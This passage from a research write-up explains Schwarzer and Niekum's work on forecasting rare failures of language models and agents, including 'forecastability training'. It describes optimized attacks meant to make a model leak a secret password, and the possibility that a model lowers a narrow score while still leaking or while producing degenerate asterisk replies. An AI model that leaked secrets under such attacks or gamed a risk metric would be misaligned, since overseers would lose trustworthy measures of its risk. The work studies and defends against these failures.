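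They then used 30% of the reworded queries to predict the largest p among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with p at or below τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but this was an easy test. The larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one, and if the split was over individual rewordings, nearly every request had versions in both sets.

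Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately made the test prompts differ from the deployment prompts. They asked a model to keep a password secret, took the test prompts from the mildest of five families of attacks, and took the deployment prompts from the other four. The typical forecast error rose from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the forecast was too low for 67 of 70 combinations of training run and password.

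Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two common measures of the overall similarity between the two sets of inputs, the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance, can't rule out such errors. If two inputs in every N come from a new and much more dangerous kind, the score exceeded by one input in N can rise by any chosen amount. For large N, the two distributions are still almost identical by either measure.

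A limit on the tail itself is more useful. Suppose that above some high score, deployment inputs are at most ρ times as common as in the test distribution. A forecast for ρ × N inputs then allows for the shift, though it still has the usual errors. In the worked example with a slope of 2 and ρ = 10, the developer would forecast for a million queries instead of 100,000, and p would rise from 64% to 87%. The developer has to estimate ρ from knowledge of the users, because a test set can't show how often people will send prompts it doesn't contain.

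### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model and keep the forecasting method fixed. At each step, their forecastability training does the following:

1. It splits a large set of inputs at random into a small fit set and a large deployment set.
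2. It forecasts the highest deployment scores from the ten highest fit scores.
3. It computes the squared errors of these forecasts, weighted so that each tenfold increase in deployment size counts equally.
4. It adjusts the model to reduce these errors, with a penalty for changing its ordinary behaviour.

The model could also reduce the errors by becoming more dangerous, for example by raising its scores on common inputs until the line reaches the rare ones. To discourage this, training applies a mask that lets a score influence the model only when the change would lower that score. The table shows why both the mask and the repeated splitting were needed for a small language model that has to keep a password secret.

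| Training | Squared forecast error | Highest probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 3 | about 0.1 |
| One fixed split, no mask | 0.33 | above 0.5 |
| One fixed split, with mask | 6.4 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| New split at every step, with mask | 0.07 | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

The errors are in squared orders of magnitude. The last version also trained for longer, so the new splits may not explain the whole improvement. Without the mask, a developer who looked only at the forecast error would have chosen a more dangerous model.

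The password game used Qwen3-0.6B. Each password had 44 fit prompts and 891 deployment prompts. Only three of these 935 prompts were attacks that a search program had optimized against the model, so a random fit set contained none of them about 87% of the time. The model trained on 33 passwords, and the tests used seven others.

In the second experiment, an agent had ten steps to reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. The risk score was the agent's regret, which an exact solver computed for every layout. Each fit set had 96 layouts and each deployment set had 1,920, so fit sets usually contained no layouts with traps, while deployment sets nearly always contained some.

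The table shows the factor by which the forecast's squared error fell. "Calibration" fits a linear correction to the forecasts on the training sets, and "direct training" lowers the risk scores without regard to the forecast.

| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | below 6 | 6 |
| Direct training | below 6 | 15 |
| Direct training and calibration | below 6 | 26 |
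| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

In the gridworld, forecastability training also raised the average return by 27%, compared with 18% for direct training, and reduced the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6.

Few real environments have an exact solver, so Schwarzer and Niekum repeated the gridworld test with scores estimated from sampled episodes. With 16 episodes per layout, the squared error fell by a factor of 30 and the average return rose from 0.76 to 0.91. With one episode per layout, the error still fell by a factor of 6.5, but the return dropped to 0.16. Noisy scores can therefore produce an agent that is much worse at its task, even though its failures are easier to forecast.

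The factor of 60 makes the password results look more useful than they are. After training, the highest probability of a leak was around 10⁻⁴¹, and developers don't need to know whether it is really 10⁻³⁸. At that level, the reduction in risk is what matters, and direct training achieved about the same reduction.

Results from a gentler version of the training are more informative, because the risks stayed large enough for a forecast to matter. This version allows scores to move back up to their original values but penalizes any further rise, and discourages changes in the spread of the highest scores. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The forecast improved for every held-out password and for 33 of 40 held-out sets of toxic prompts. The reductions in error are modest partly because rank noise remains. Even perfectly straight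 tails under the same restrictions would have reduced the error by factors of only about 4.7 and 6.2.

### Predictable failures and safety

A low forecast error has to be reported together with the level of risk, because a model that always fails is easy to predict. In some of the harder password games, the untrained model's worst prompt made it leak the password almost every time, so a forecast of certain failure had a tiny error. Training can also lower overall risk while making some inputs riskier. In each of the 40 held-out sets of toxic prompts, the gentler training raised the risk of at least one prompt, in the worst case by a factor of ten.

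Training can also lower a risk score without removing the failure. The password score measures only the first word of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 full responses from a larger model. Before training, 388 contained the password, 170 of them only after the first word. After either forecastability training or direct training, none did. The improvement also held for five forecasting methods that the training had not used, including a GPD fit. Both checks are good evidence that the training did more than exploit one measurement.

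An earlier attempt on the toxic prompts shows why such checks are necessary. Forecast errors fell in all 12 runs, by average factors of up to 326, but most replies from the models that Schwarzer and Niekum checked were just asterisks. The penalty for changing ordinary behaviour had applied to the first word of the model's private reasoning instead of the first word of its reply. Direct training with the same penalty had the same result. When the penalty applied to the first word of the reply, the gentler training left 79 of 80 ordinary replies normal.

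The most important limitation is that the training sets contained the same kinds of rare input as the tests. The tests had new passwords and layouts but the same types of attack and density of traps. Training also reduced the error by a factor of about 59 when test and deployment prompts came from different families, but only because it used examples of both. Training requires scores for deployment-sized sets too, so a developer who needs a single forecast could often measure the risk directly. The method makes more sense for a developer who needs many forecasts from small tests, such as one for each new customer's set of tasks.

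A stricter experiment would leave one family of attacks out of training and include it only in the deployment set. If the forecast stayed accurate, that would be evidence that training had changed how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. Until someone runs this test, a developer should assume that the forecast is accurate only for the kinds of input on which the model was trained to be predictable.
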